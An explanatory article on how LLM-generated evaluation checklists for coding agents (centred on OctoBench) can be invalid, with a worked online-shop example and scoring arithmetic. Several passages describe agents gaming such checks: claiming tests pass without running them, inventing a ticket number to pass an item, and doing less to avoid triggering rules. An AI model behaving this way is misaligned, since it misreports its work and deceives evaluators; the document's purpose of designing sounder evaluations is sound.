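# Validity criteria for automatically generated evaluation checklists

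## How a generated checklist turns behaviour into a score

In AI evaluation, a checklist is a list of yes-or-no statements about what a system should have done on a task. A judge, usually a language model, reads a record of what the system did and marks each statement as met or not met. The score is the share of statements met, or a variant of it. Researchers use these scores to compare models, and some also use them as a reward signal in training. People wrote the early checklists by hand. Another language model, called the generator, now writes many of them, because a single benchmark can need thousands of statements.

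The quality of the generated statements is separate from how well the judge applies them. A judge can apply a badly written statement with perfect consistency, and the resulting score will look just like one from a well-written statement.

### One item and one verdict

*OCTOBENCH* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, January 2026) presents the OctoBench benchmark for coding agents, which are language models that read files, run commands and edit code within a software project. Every checklist item is a short description that begins "Check whether the assistant ...". For example, if the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) forbids emoji, an item might read "Check whether the assistant avoids emoji in all of its responses."

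Each item also has an identifier and a type. Of the 7,098 items in the benchmark, 5,622 have the type "compliance", which covers formats, styles and policies. Only 889 concern whether the agent wrote the code the task required. The score therefore mostly reflects whether an agent followed its instructions while working, and an agent can write the required code and still score poorly.

The judge receives the checklist and the trajectory, the full record of the agent's messages, tool calls and results. In OctoBench, a logging program between the agent and the model stores every exchange. Software then merges the logs into one conversation, numbers the agent's turns and shortens very long outputs. The judge is instructed to consider all of the agent's turns, including tool calls and any available written reasoning. For each item, the judge returns success or failure, which is scored as 1 or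 0. Items receive no partial credit, so in the emoji example, one stray emoji in forty turns counts the same as hundreds.

### From overall grades to generated lists

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of rubric detail, adapted from educational assessment. A holistic rubric gives one overall judgement, an analytic rubric grades each dimension of quality separately, and an atomic rubric reduces each criterion to a minimal yes-or-no proposition. Overall grades do not show why a response did badly, and graders often disagree about them.

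One approach is to score only what a program can check. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) noted in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* that an instruction like "write with a funny tone" has no clear standard. Their benchmark, IFEval, instead used 25 types of instruction, such as minimum word counts and bans on commas, across 541 prompts. They reported the share of instructions that a model followed and the share of prompts in which it followed all of them. GPT-4 scored 83.57% on the first measure and 76.89% on the second.

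Even program checks misjudged some responses. If the instruction is to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, a simple text match marks the response as a failure. Zhou and colleagues added a looser check that strips formatting and ignores opening or closing lines, but they acknowledged that it would wrongly pass some other responses.

A program cannot check most instructions. Qin, Song and colleagues (2024), in *InFoBench*, had experts break 500 instructions into 2,250 yes-or-no questions. The instruction to make a questionnaire that helps hotel guests write reviews became three questions: is the text a questionnaire, is it designed for hotel guests, and is it helpful for writing reviews? Qin and colleagues noted that the last question is a problem because people disagree about what "helpful" means.

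They also tested whether the questions made graders more consistent. Three experts graded five models' responses to 50 instructions, first on a scale from 1 to 5 and then with the yes-or-no questions. For every pair of models, the researchers converted each expert's grades into better, equal or worse, and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.284 with the overall grades and 0.532 with the questions. The gain is large, but the sample was small, and the experts always used the questions second, so some of the gain may come from their having already read the responses.

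When GPT-4 did the judging in the same study, it matched the experts' majority answer 89% of the time and cost $19.40, compared with $1,416 for the experts. Writing the questions was now the bottleneck, and Qin and colleagues suggested automating that too.

TICK, a method that Cook and colleagues published in 2024, gives a model the instruction and prompts it to write the checklist directly. According to Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, TICK's prompt limited each checklist to two to eight items. Furuhashi and colleagues tried six ways of generating checklists and found none that worked best across judges and tasks.

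A second approach shows the generator sample responses as well as the instruction. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), the researchers produced responses of varying quality, then prompted a model to list the ways a response could fail. In a manual comparison on 50 instructions, they preferred these checklists 56% of the time and the directly generated ones 38% of the time. The largest difference was in atomicity (whether each item covers a single requirement), at 90 against 68. They then generated checklists for 130,000 instructions and used them for training.

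By 2026 there were enough variants of the method to warrant a software library. Zhou and Tan (2026), in *AutoChecklist*, found that the variants all share the same structure: generate the items, optionally refine them (by removing duplicates, for example), then score a response.

### The OctoBench pipeline

OctoBench follows this structure with longer inputs. Its 217 coding tasks run in 34 software environments and under three scaffolds (Claude Code, Kilo and Droid), the programs that connect a language model to files and tools. Annotators wrote 72 of the tasks by hand, used a model to expand the set to 217, and checked samples of the additions. An agent's instructions on a task can come from the system prompt, the user's requests, policy files in the project, documentation for particular skills, memory files, and the definitions of the tools it may call.

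Some of these instructions never appear on the user's screen. A scaffold may insert a reminder halfway through a run, or load a document only when the agent needs it. A generator given only the task description would miss these instructions. Ding and colleagues therefore ran a reference agent based on GPT-5.1 on each task 16 times and recorded the trajectories.

GPT-5.1 then read each trajectory and proposed items for every source of instructions that appeared in it. Next, it merged the lists for each task and removed duplicates. The final checklists average 32.7 items per task. Because the items come from the reference runs, they can cover only instructions that appeared in at least one of those runs.

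People and models then reviewed the merged lists together, people spot-checked 20% of them, and pairs of annotators audited a sample of items. After these checks, the eight models under test attempted the tasks, three times each. Three judge models scored every trajectory, and the published scores are averages across the judges.

Some models had more than one role in this pipeline. GPT-5.1 powered the reference agent, wrote the checklist items and served as one of the three judges, but it was not among the models tested. The other two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, were also tested. Ding and colleagues looked for signs that judges favour themselves and found none in the rankings. For example, Gemini 3 Pro's own scores placed it fourth, one rank behind Claude Sonnet 4.5.

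### Two ways to add up the verdicts

OctoBench reports two numbers. The check item success rate (CSR) is the average share of items passed:

CSR = (1/N) × Σ (items passed in task i ÷ items that count in task i)

Here N is the number of tasks and the sum runs over all of them. The instance success rate (ISR) is the all-or-nothing version:

ISR = (number of tasks in which every item that counts was passed) ÷ N

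If an agent passes 29 of 30 items on one task and 10 of 10 on another, its CSR is (0.967 + 1) ÷ 2, or about 98%. Its ISR is 50%, because one failed item fails the whole first task. InFoBench would instead pool the items and report 39 out of 40, or 97.5%, which gives tasks with longer checklists more weight, whereas CSR weights every task equally.

On OctoBench, the same models scored between 79.75% and 85.64% on CSR but between 9.66% and 28.11% on ISR. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest on both. Ding and colleagues take the gap as a sign that agents struggle to follow every rule over a long task. That interpretation depends on the checklist items being correct, because one wrong item can cause a task to be marked as failed even if the agent handled it perfectly.

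Not every item counts, because some are conditional. A project's policy file might prescribe a format for commit messages, the notes that accompany saved changes to code. If the agent never commits anything, there is no message to check. OctoBench leaves such an item out of both formulas, so it counts neither as a pass nor as a failure. Furuhashi and colleagues handled the same problem by letting the judge answer "n/a".

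Leaving these items out is fairer than guessing, but two agents on the same task may then be scored on different items. An agent that does less may also trigger fewer of the rules it could break. Ding and colleagues list this kind of strategic avoidance among the problems for future work.

### Why agreement is not enough

A measurement is reliable if repeating it, with the same judge or a different one, gives the same result. It is valid if the score supports the conclusion someone draws from it. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, links reliability to random error and validity to systematic error. Averaging over many items tends to cancel out random errors but not systematic ones, which push the score in one direction.

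In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% presented evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure.

Reliability limits validity. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that if a test has a reliability of 0.40, its correlation with a perfectly measured outcome cannot exceed the square root of 0.40, about 0.63. But high reliability does not guarantee validity, since the text match that failed the bold postscript would make the same error every time.

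*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) gives an even simpler case: a judge that always picks the first of two answers would be perfectly consistent. The paper found milder versions of this bias in Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which both scored at least 0.95 on repeat reliability but chose a given position at rates 19 and 12.5 percentage points away from an even split. This particular bias does not carry over to checklists, because a yes-or-no item has no first and second answer, but a judge can still answer checklist items consistently and be wrong.

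A judge's verdicts can also be stable because it misses changes that matter. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited scientific claims in two ways. Some edits changed only the style, and others made the claim broader or more certain than its evidence allowed, with human annotators deciding the direction of the change. Seven judges correctly kept their verdict after 94.5% of the style edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it.

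The case closest to a faulty checklist item is in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026). An agent that writes "the booking record says Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona" is reporting an error, but a judge told to flag any contradiction may count the sentence as false. An earlier version of the study had reported that agents in a team produced more false statements when they could read each other's messages, and had concluded that errors were spreading between them, but its count may have included such reports.

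Rodrigues had three judges re-score outputs from a later version of the experiment. Message-sharing raised the rate by 0.20 when the judges counted every mention of a wrong value. The rate did not rise when they counted only the wrong values that an agent asserted as its own (the estimate was −0.02, with a 95% interval that included zero). The judges agreed about equally well on both measures (kappa was 0.775 for mentions and 0.763 for assertions), so their agreement did not show which measure matched the study's conclusion. Rodrigues withdrew the original claim. The new labels also come from models, and the human labels meant to check them are still pending.

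Ding and colleagues call OctoBench's judging reliable because no model's rank changes by more than one place when the judge changes. That is reasonable evidence that the ranking is stable, but the scores vary more. ChatGLM-4.6, for example, has an ISR of 15.10% under GPT-5.1 and 10.74% under Gemini 3 Pro. All three judges also use the same 7,098 checklist items, so if an item checks for something the task never required, they can all mark it the same way and be wrong about the agent.

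The items therefore need a check of their own. The questions that Ding and colleagues put to their human annotators break down into four criteria:

- **Unambiguous:** competent readers with the same evidence understand the item in the same way.
- **Binary-decidable:** the evidence settles the item as yes or no, without a judgement of degree.
- **Grounded:** the agent's instructions state or clearly imply the demand, and the judge has the records it needs to check it.
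- **Non-duplicating:** no other item in the checklist scores the same requirement.

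## What each criterion requires of an item

An item can read well and still be faulty, so annotators need a test for each criterion and a way to repair items that fail it. *RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the ways rubrics fail. Three experts criticised 85 rubrics, some human-written and some generated, and revised their list of failures over four rounds until further rubrics revealed no new kinds. Their manual explains when to apply each label and when a different one fits better.

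An invented example makes the tests concrete. Suppose an online shop uses a coding agent, which works under three sources of instructions:

- The user's request is "Add a CSV export for orders. Leave the JSON export as it is." (CSV stores a table as plain text, with commas between the values. JSON is a text format built from named fields, or keys.)
- A policy file in the repository has four rules. Every new public function has type annotations (labels for the kind of data it handles) and a docstring (a short description). The agent runs the test suite before it reports a task as finished. If the agent commits, the commit message begins with the ticket number. Error messages are clear.
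- The definition of a tool called `edit_file` specifies that each call is a JSON object with two required keys, `path` and `new_text`.

### Unambiguous

To test whether competent readers will understand an item the same way, two annotators can each describe a behaviour that would barely pass and one that would barely fail, working separately and before they see any run. If their examples conflict, the item needs rewriting.

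Qi and colleagues have annotators label an item subjective if it contains a word that expresses a judgement, such as "clear", "appropriate" or "professional", and nothing that narrows the word's meaning. A list of required contents, a threshold, a few examples of what counts, or a decision rule is enough to avoid the label, even if the word remains somewhat open to interpretation. "Check whether the assistant writes clear error messages" will probably be labelled subjective, because one annotator may take "clear" to mean grammatical and another may take it to mean that the message tells the user what to fix.

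A repaired version might be "Check whether every error message in the CSV export names the order that failed." This is much easier to apply, but the policy file doesn't require messages to name the order.

Unclear scope is harder to spot because every word in the item can be ordinary. An example is "Check whether the assistant leaves the JSON export unchanged." Suppose the assistant moves a date-formatting function out of the JSON export's file so that a second export can use it too. The JSON output stays the same but the code changes, so the assistant passes if "the JSON export" means the output and fails if it means the code.

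*RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from spreadsheets. A user wants a Total column on one sheet and no changes to the others, and the rubric includes the item "no other sheet is modified". One attempt restyles a header on another sheet. The item leaves unclear whether restyling counts as a modification, so the verdict depends on the judge.

In both examples, the user's words allow two readings. The safest repair is an item that fails only agents that would fail under both. For the shop, that could be "Check whether the JSON export produces the same output for the same orders as it did before the task." Changing the output violates the request under either reading, but an agent that only moved some code has not clearly violated it.

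Whether an item is clear also depends on what the judge can see. In *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), the judge receives a response and a single item, without the task. "States that the P/E is equivalent to 22.2x" is therefore unacceptable under the paper's writing guide, because the judge cannot tell which company or year the price-to-earnings ratio is for. The repaired item names T-Mobile and 2024. OctoBench's judge reads the whole trajectory, so an item can refer to "the ticket number in the user's request" and still make sense.

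The borderline cases here are technical terms. A layperson may not know what a "public function" is, but programmers in a given language mostly share a convention for what counts as one. The definition refers to competent readers, so the term is acceptable if the annotators and the judge know the convention. If the project mixes conventions, the item should specify which functions it covers.

### Binary-decidable

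An item can be easy to understand and still require a judgement of degree. For example, "Check whether the CSV export runs quickly" is easy to understand, but it sets no time limit, so the evaluator has to decide how fast counts as "quickly".

An annotator can find a hidden grade like this by imagining a series of runs, each slightly worse than the last, and looking for the point where a pass becomes a fail. If neither the item nor the instructions specify that point, each judge has to choose one. The usual repair is to add a threshold, such as exporting 10,000 orders in under five seconds. But the shop's instructions don't mention speed, so there is no basis for a threshold here, and the right repair is to delete the item.

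Sometimes the generator drops a threshold that the instructions contain. For example, "Check whether the assistant adds type annotations to new public functions" has no clear answer if the agent annotates four of five such functions. The policy file's rule covers every new public function, so restoring "every" fixes the item.

The item "Check whether every new public function has type annotations and a docstring" conflates two requirements, and an agent may meet only one of them. Qi and colleagues call an item non-atomic if it bundles requirements that a judge could score independently and gives no rule for partial credit. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) note that judges score inconsistently when criteria are bundled, in *Direct Reasoning Optimization*, a paper on training models for tasks without checkable answers.

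Logically, "A and B" is false if either part is false, and a benchmark's designers could remove some of the inconsistency by instructing judges to read every item that way. But an agent that wrote all the annotations and no docstrings would still get the same result as one that wrote neither, and the verdict would not show which part was missing. Splitting the item solves both problems.

An item that joins two requirements with "and" does not always need to be split. To decide, an annotator can ask whether an agent that met only one of them would deserve any credit. Tkachenko and colleagues would split "Includes the Greek alphabet and states that it has 24 letters", but they keep the latitude and longitude of the Imperial Palace in Tokyo together because a longitude is of little use without a latitude. Similarly, "Check whether every `edit_file` call includes both required keys" can stay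 as one item because a call with a path but no text changes nothing useful.

Some requirements, perhaps including the rule about clear error messages, have no good yes-or-no form. In their survey of rubric methods, Chen and colleagues cite JudgmentBench, a benchmark of expert legal tasks where comparing two responses directly worked substantially better than scoring each against a rubric. The quality of those responses did not break down into parts that a judge could verify separately. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that because OctoBench includes only checkable rules, it may under-represent qualities such as how clearly an agent explains its work.

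### Grounded

An item must be grounded in two ways. Its requirement needs a basis in the agent's instructions, and the judge needs records, a reference answer or a procedure to base the verdict on. An item can meet one of these conditions and fail the other. The table shows the results of both tests for four items from the shop.

| Check whether ... | Do the instructions require it? | Can the judge check it? |
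|---|---|---|
| the assistant runs the test suite before reporting the task as finished | Yes, in the policy file | Yes, from the order of commands and messages |
| the CSV export contains the correct total for every order | Yes, a usable export must be correct | No, unless the judge has the expected totals |
| the assistant uses Python's built-in `csv` module | No | Yes, from the code |
| the export would stay fast with ten times as many orders | No | No |

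The `csv` module item is the more misleading of the two mixed cases. Judges will agree on it because they can all check the code for the module, but an agent that wrote a correct export with another library loses a point for not doing something the task never required. The item on totals is a fair requirement, but the judge must guess or redo the calculation.

Papers use "ungrounded" differently, which matters when comparing their results. In Qi and colleagues' catalogue, it refers only to the verdict. They classify an item with no basis in the instructions as "misaligned" or "rigid".

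An annotator can test the requirement by underlining the words that justify the item. Tkachenko and colleagues build this check into generation by requiring their model to attach a short quotation from the prompt to each explicit requirement it lists. The annotator can test the verdict by naming the message, tool result or reference value that would settle the item.

Qi and colleagues describe three ways in which that second test fails. A task may have a definite answer that the judge lacks, as with the order totals. An item may require open-ended checking, such as "all facts are true", without specifying how many facts to check or which sources to trust. Or an item may depend on an unstated standard of measurement, as "exactly 20 pages" depends on the font and margins. The fixes are to supply the answer, limit the check, and state the standard. For the shop, the item could list the expected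 totals for three sample orders.

The annotator should apply this test to the same record the judge will see. Ding and colleagues intend OctoBench's shortened tool outputs to keep whatever the judge needs. But if the shortening removed the last lines of a long test log, an item about the test results would lose its evidence, and an annotator reading the full log would not notice.

The ticket number shows how the two senses can interact. The policy file requires one in commit messages, and a judge can see whether a message begins with one, but the user never supplied it. An honest agent that reports this and omits the number fails "Check whether the commit message begins with the ticket number", while an agent that invents "SHOP-123" may pass. Tkachenko and colleagues screen for this with a provenance check. If an item requires a specific name, number or quotation, that detail must come from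 the task, ordinary reasoning from the task, or common knowledge. Otherwise they drop the item or reword it so that the correct behaviour passes. Here, the item could accept either the ticket number from the request or a statement that the request contained none.

Implied requirements are the hardest cases. If a customer's name contains a comma, the name will be split across two columns unless the export puts quotation marks around it. The user never mentioned quotation marks, but the file would be wrong without them. Qi and colleagues also give credit for an implied requirement in their example of a good rubric. The prompt is only to write Python code to parse CSV, but the rubric gives three points for handling quoted commas.

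Hasanbeig and colleagues go further in a spreadsheet example where the user asks only for a Total column. One attempt fills the column with formulas, and another pastes the same numbers as constants. The researchers consider it a flaw that no checklist item rewards the formulas, because the requester "plainly cares about" later edits. A stricter reader could call such an item over-specified, since the pasted totals are correct at delivery. The argument for the comma item is stronger because failing it makes the delivered file wrong. Whether an item should reward formulas depends on what users of such workbooks normally expect, and it would be better to state that expectation in the task than to leave it to the checklist.

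### Items that demand too much or too little

Over-specification means demanding a method, wording or format that the task does not require. The `csv` module item is one example. Qi and colleagues distinguish these "rigid" items from "misaligned" ones, which grade the wrong objective, such as a haiku rubric that awards half its points for academic citations. They do not count an item as rigid if the instructions impose the strictness.

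Tkachenko and colleagues apply two tests before adding an item. In the negative test, they check whether a response could satisfy the item and still get the central question wrong. In the inverse test, they check whether a response could answer the question correctly by another route and still fail the item. If either is possible, they drop the item or reduce its importance.

These tests suit questions with a central answer, but they need changing for an agent that must also follow rules. For example, an item that checks whether the agent ran the test suite fails the negative test, because an agent could run the suite and still write a broken export. It also fails the inverse test, because an agent could write a perfect export without running the suite. The item is still valid because the policy file requires that step. For a compliance item, a better test for over-specification is whether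 an agent could follow every instruction and still fail the item. The usual repair is to check the result instead of the method, for example by checking that the export produces valid CSV without requiring a particular library.

The opposite fault is under-specification, where an item requires less than the instructions do. An annotator can detect it by asking whether an agent could break the instruction and still pass. For example, an agent could pass the item "Check whether the assistant runs the test suite" by running the tests once, after reporting that it had finished.

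"Check whether the assistant states that the tests pass" is a poor item because an agent can say so without running them. Qi and colleagues call a rubric hackable if a response can earn full marks by inflating a surface feature, such as a keyword or a count. Tkachenko and colleagues flag items that check whether a model declares a method rather than whether it carried the method out correctly.

The rule's wording complicates the repair of the testing item. An agent that runs the tests at the start, then edits the code, then reports completion has literally followed the rule to run them "before" reporting. The rule's purpose is presumably to test the finished code, so a stricter item would require a run after the last edit to the code. That seems a fair implication of the rule, but it is an interpretation. A benchmark's designers could avoid the dispute by writing "after the last edit" into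 the policy file.

### How a reference run becomes a requirement

OctoBench's generator writes items from a reference agent's runs. This method captures instructions that appear only during a run, but it also makes over-specified items more likely.

Suppose the shop's reference agent opens the JSON export, copies its structure into a new file called `export_csv.py`, and runs the tests in quiet mode. Because the instructions are general, a generator that must produce many precise, checkable items may take details from the run. It could write "Check whether the assistant creates `export_csv.py`" or "Check whether the assistant reads the JSON export before writing the CSV export." Both items are clear and easy to verify. But an agent that adds a correct function to an existing file fails the first item, even though nobody told it to create a new file.

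Checking the items against the reference run will not reveal which ones fit it too closely, because the reference agent did exactly what they describe. In a check of this kind, Xu and colleagues have a model propose yes-or-no items and then verify that a reference answer satisfies each one. This catches items that a correct answer cannot meet. The researchers also warn that items tailored to one query can amplify the quirks of the sampled outputs.

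Careful wording solves part of the problem. OctoBench's item descriptions avoid references to a particular trajectory, and *DRACO* (2026), which presents a method for training agents with changing rubrics, likewise warns against exact variable names and values in its generation prompt. Removing the filename would fix the `export_csv.py` item, but the item about reading the JSON export first has no unusual detail to remove and still turns one agent's habit into a rule.

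More runs help only if they differ from one another. OctoBench's 16 runs per task all came from one reference agent, so they may share habits. The pipeline also merges the items from all the runs, so a habit that appears in only one run could still enter the checklist unless a later review removes it.

Hasanbeig and colleagues instead recommend using attempts from different model families, with different settings. If an attempt that a reviewer would call correct fails an item, the item may be faulty. They also found reason to distrust single references. In one experiment, they repaired rubrics using attempts from three model families, and reviewer agents audited 19 repairs that a single attempt had not prompted. The benchmark's reference workbook was wrong in 11 of the 19. These were tasks on which the attempts had exposed a problem, so the figure does not estimate how often references are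 wrong in general. However, the reviewers judged four of the repairs to be regressions, and some regressions came from accepting a mistake that all three models had made.

### Triggers and prohibitions

A conditional item has two parts, a trigger that states when the item applies and a requirement, and either can be faulty. For example, "Check whether the commit message begins with the ticket number" states no trigger. If the agent never commits, one judge may exclude the item and another may fail the agent because there is no message.

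Adding the condition "if the assistant commits its changes" can still leave judges disagreeing about whether an item applies. Suppose the agent runs the commit command, an automatic check rejects the commit, and the agent then offers the commit message to the user in its final reply. Given the same record and the same item wording, a judge who looks for a commit in the repository will decide that the item does not apply, while a judge who looks for an attempt to commit will apply it and examine the message.

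An annotator can test the trigger by covering up the requirement and deciding from the record alone whether the item applies. If two annotators disagree about that, the trigger is too loose. A tighter version names an event in the record: "If a commit command succeeded, check whether its message begins with the ticket number from the request, or the assistant reports that the request contained none." Ding and colleagues found loose triggers among the faults that remained in OctoBench's checklists after review. Overall, the remaining faults clustered in items about tool definitions and skill documents, where the interfaces are implicit and the work takes several steps.

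A precise trigger can also let a violation go unpenalized. If the user had asked the agent to commit its work and the agent never did, the item on message format would not apply. A separate, unconditional item should check whether the agent committed. In general, an action that the instructions require should not serve only as a trigger.

Prohibitions raise a related problem because an agent can satisfy them by doing nothing. An agent that stops after reading the user's request has left the JSON export unchanged. Tkachenko and colleagues flag most negative items for this reason. For example, they would replace "Does not fabricate data" with an item that checks whether the response calculates with the values in the prompt. They make exceptions for necessary safety rules and for common misconceptions where the negative form is the only sensible one.

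There is a case for keeping more of the negative items. Chen and colleagues point out that when a task has many valid answers, the typical errors can be easier to list than the features of a good answer. Tkachenko and colleagues also encourage "Does not ..." items for likely mistakes in their writing guide. In the shop example, the user issued an explicit prohibition, so a checklist without it would be incomplete. The item could include a trigger, "if the assistant edited any file", so that the idle agent gets no credit. Alternatively, the prohibition could stay unconditional, with a separate item for adding the CSV export. The idle agent would then get some credit but fail the most important item.

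### Non-duplicating

The easiest duplicates to spot are paraphrases, such as "every new public function has a docstring" and "all new public functions have a written description in the code". Qi and colleagues suggest a remove-one test, in which an item is redundant if the checklist still evaluates the same things without it and only the distribution of points changes.

For the harder cases, let P(A) be the set of runs that pass item A, and P(B) the set that pass item B.

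- Paraphrase: P(A) = P(B). Any run that passes one item passes the other.
- Subsumption: P(A) is a proper subset of P(B). Passing A guarantees passing B, but not the reverse.
- Contradiction: P(A) and P(B) have no runs in common, so no agent can pass both.

If an agent wrote at least one new public function, passing "every new public function has a docstring" guarantees passing "at least one new public function has a docstring", so the first item subsumes the second. Qi and colleagues count this as redundancy, but they do not count prerequisites, such as "valid JSON" for "has the required keys" or "code compiles" for "passes tests". This looks inconsistent at first, because if a judge can credit keys only in a valid JSON object, every call that passes the keys item also passes the validity item, and the keys item subsumes it.

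The two cases differ in how many requirements lie behind the items. The definition of `edit_file` contains two, one about syntax and one about content. An agent can get the syntax right but leave out `path`, and fixing that is different from adding a missing bracket. The policy file contains only one requirement about docstrings, and "at least one" is a weaker version that isn't in the file. So an annotator who finds a subset relation should count the requirements in the instructions. Two requirements justify two items, even if one depends on the other.

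*DRACO* includes a stricter rule in its generation prompt: two rubrics measure the same thing if one observable mistake would make both fail. Under that rule, the two JSON items look like duplicates, since one missing bracket fails both. The rule makes sense, particularly in training, where the agent would be penalized twice for one mistake. Making the second item conditional is a reasonable compromise: "If the call is valid JSON, check whether it includes both required keys." Either a missing bracket or a missing key then fails only one item.

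Two items can also overlap without one strictly entailing the other. *Common Structural Design Features of Rubrics May Represent a Threat to Validity* (Humphry and Heldsinger, 2014) examines a rubric for school writing tests in Western Australia. One criterion described a story with a beginning and a complication, and another described a text with two or more connected ideas. A student who achieved the first had "almost by definition" achieved the second, so the two marks gave less separate information than they appeared to. Humphry and Heldsinger do not require full independence, since all the criteria concern writing, but they want no obvious overlap.

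The same check should cover contradictions, which OctoBench's annotators also looked for. Contradictions can arise when a generator merges items from different runs. For example, if one reference run put a function in a new file and another added it to an existing file, the merged list might require both locations. The right repair is to delete both items, because the instructions allowed either location.

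Other contradictions come from the instructions themselves. If the system prompt bans emoji and the user demands them, a checklist item for each instruction has a basis, but every agent must fail one. Ding and colleagues kept such conflicts out of the main benchmark and put them in a separate set of 32 tasks, where a judge records which instruction the agent followed. A pass-or-fail item for these conflicts would need a rule about which source takes priority. For ordinary tasks, Xu and colleagues' reference check also helps rule out contradictions, because no two items can contradict each other if one answer actually satisfies them all.

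### Where the criteria conflict

Changing an item to meet one criterion can make it worse under another, most clearly when the change is to split it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) require each item in *LEXRUBRIC*, a benchmark of legal questions with 12,337 expert-written items, to assess one thing, so citing a legal provision, identifying when it applies and applying it to the facts should be three items. They also want items that do not repeatedly assess the same legal point. But a response that starts from the wrong provision may well fail all three items, so splitting can penalize a single error three times.

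The shop has the same problem. "Check whether the assistant adds a CSV export function with type annotations and a docstring" is conflated because it combines three requirements. If it is split into three items, an agent that writes no function could fail all three for one omission. Triggers can again prevent this if the annotation and docstring items apply only when the agent wrote a new public function, but judges then have more triggers to interpret.

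Precision can conflict with grounding. "Check whether the assistant writes clear error messages" follows the policy file, but judges will interpret it in different ways. "Check whether every error message names the order that failed" is easy to judge, but an agent could write helpful messages without naming the order. Neither version meets all the criteria, and rewording will not help because the instructions do not define a clear error message.

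A benchmark's designers can keep the general wording and add examples that illustrate "clear" without being compulsory, which satisfies Qi and colleagues' rule on subjective terms but leaves the judge some discretion. They can also drop the item, or change the policy file to require error messages to name the order and then rerun the agents. Changing the policy file is the cleanest option where the designers control the instructions, because the agent and the judge then work to the same standard. OctoBench's annotators took a related approach by selecting policy-file rules that allow a clear yes or no, such as naming conventions and import order.

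Making an item self-contained carries a similar risk. Tkachenko and colleagues replace "mentions any of the actors in *The Princess Bride*" with a list of 18 names, so that the judge does not have to look anything up. The list then becomes the standard, so a response would fail if the only actor it correctly names is missing from the list.

Given these conflicts, it makes sense to check that the requirement is based on the instructions before improving the item's wording. If the agent was never given the requirement, better wording cannot make the item valid, and it can hide the problem by making judges agree.

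### Coverage, relevance and weighting

A checklist can measure a task poorly even if every item is valid. "Check whether every new public function has a docstring" meets all four criteria, but if it were the only item for the shop's task, an agent whose CSV export did not work could still get full marks.

A coverage test starts from the instructions and looks for matching items, the reverse of the grounding test. Qi and colleagues have annotators list the prompt's core requirements and check whether at least one item covers each. Tkachenko and colleagues have a model label each requirement as covered, partly covered or uncovered. The model must cite the item that would fail a response for breaking that requirement, and a general item such as "the response addresses the question" earns no credit. Hasanbeig and colleagues look for gaps by comparing attempts. If two attempts differ in a way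 that matters but receive the same score, an item may be missing.

Educational measurement has terms for both sides of this problem. Humphry and Heldsinger cite the psychometrician Samuel Messick, who described two main threats to validity: construct under-representation, where the test misses part of what it should measure, and construct-irrelevant variance, where something else affects the scores. A missing item for the CSV export is an example of under-representation, and the item on the `csv` module would add irrelevant variance. The four criteria guard mostly against irrelevant variance.

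They also do little about unnecessary work. Suppose the shop's agent adds a correct export and then rewrites the project's documentation, introducing several errors. The score stays the same unless an item covers the documentation. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) likens ordinary rubric scores to recall, the share of wanted content that a response contains. Such scores do not measure precision, which the paper defines as the share of the response that is both necessary and correct. It cites a count of RubricHub, a widely used training dataset, in which 90.2% of the items check that something is present and only 8.6% that something is absent.

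An item can also be valid and relevant without separating good agents from bad ones. Tkachenko and colleagues leave out requirements that any plausible response would meet, such as answering in English when the prompt is in English. Hasanbeig and colleagues treat identical verdicts across all attempts only as a warning sign, because every agent may rightly obey an important safety rule. Whether to keep an item that every agent passes depends on the checklist's purpose. The item adds nothing to a ranking, but it belongs in a check of whether an agent followed its rules.

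Finally, valid items may carry the wrong weights. Qi and colleagues test for this by calculating what share of the score a response can earn if it fails only the core requirement. In one example, the task is a memo on whether to freeze a project. A faulty rubric gives five points each for the filename, a reported error figure and clear headings, but only one for the recommendation. A memo without the right recommendation can still earn 15 of 16 points, or 94%. Their better version gives the recommendation five of nine points, so the same memo can earn at most 44%.

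Checklists without explicit weights have the same problem, but it is harder to see. OctoBench counts every applicable item within a task equally, so a requirement's weight depends on how many items the generator wrote about it. If the shop's checklist had one item on whether the CSV export works and six on docstrings, annotations and commit messages, style would count six times as much as the feature the user requested.

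## How faulty items change a score

How much a faulty item distorts a score depends on the fault and on how the benchmark combines its verdicts. Simple arithmetic gives the size of most of these effects if the assumptions are explicit. The first case is a score equal to the share of items passed.

### Ambiguous items

Suppose a system meets a requirement in a share p of its runs, and the item is so unclear that the judge returns the wrong verdict with probability e. Assume that e is the same for every system, and the same whether or not the system met the requirement. A run then passes if it met the requirement and the judge was right, or if it didn't and the judge was wrong:

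observed pass rate = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

If the judge gives the wrong verdict with probability e, whether or not a system meets the requirement, the gap between two systems' observed scores is their true gap multiplied by 1 − 2e. For example, if two systems meet the requirements 90% and 80% of the time and e is 0.1, their observed scores are 82% and 74%, so a 10-point gap shrinks to 8. At e = 0.5 the verdicts are random and the gap disappears. It also disappears if the record lacks the evidence for an item and the judge guesses.

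More tasks won't restore the gap, because the shrinkage is the same at any sample size.

Judges often err more in one direction than the other. Sensitivity is the probability that the judge passes a requirement the system met, and specificity is the probability that it fails one the system did not meet. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) shows that the gap shrinks because it is multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 − 2e when both error rates equal e.

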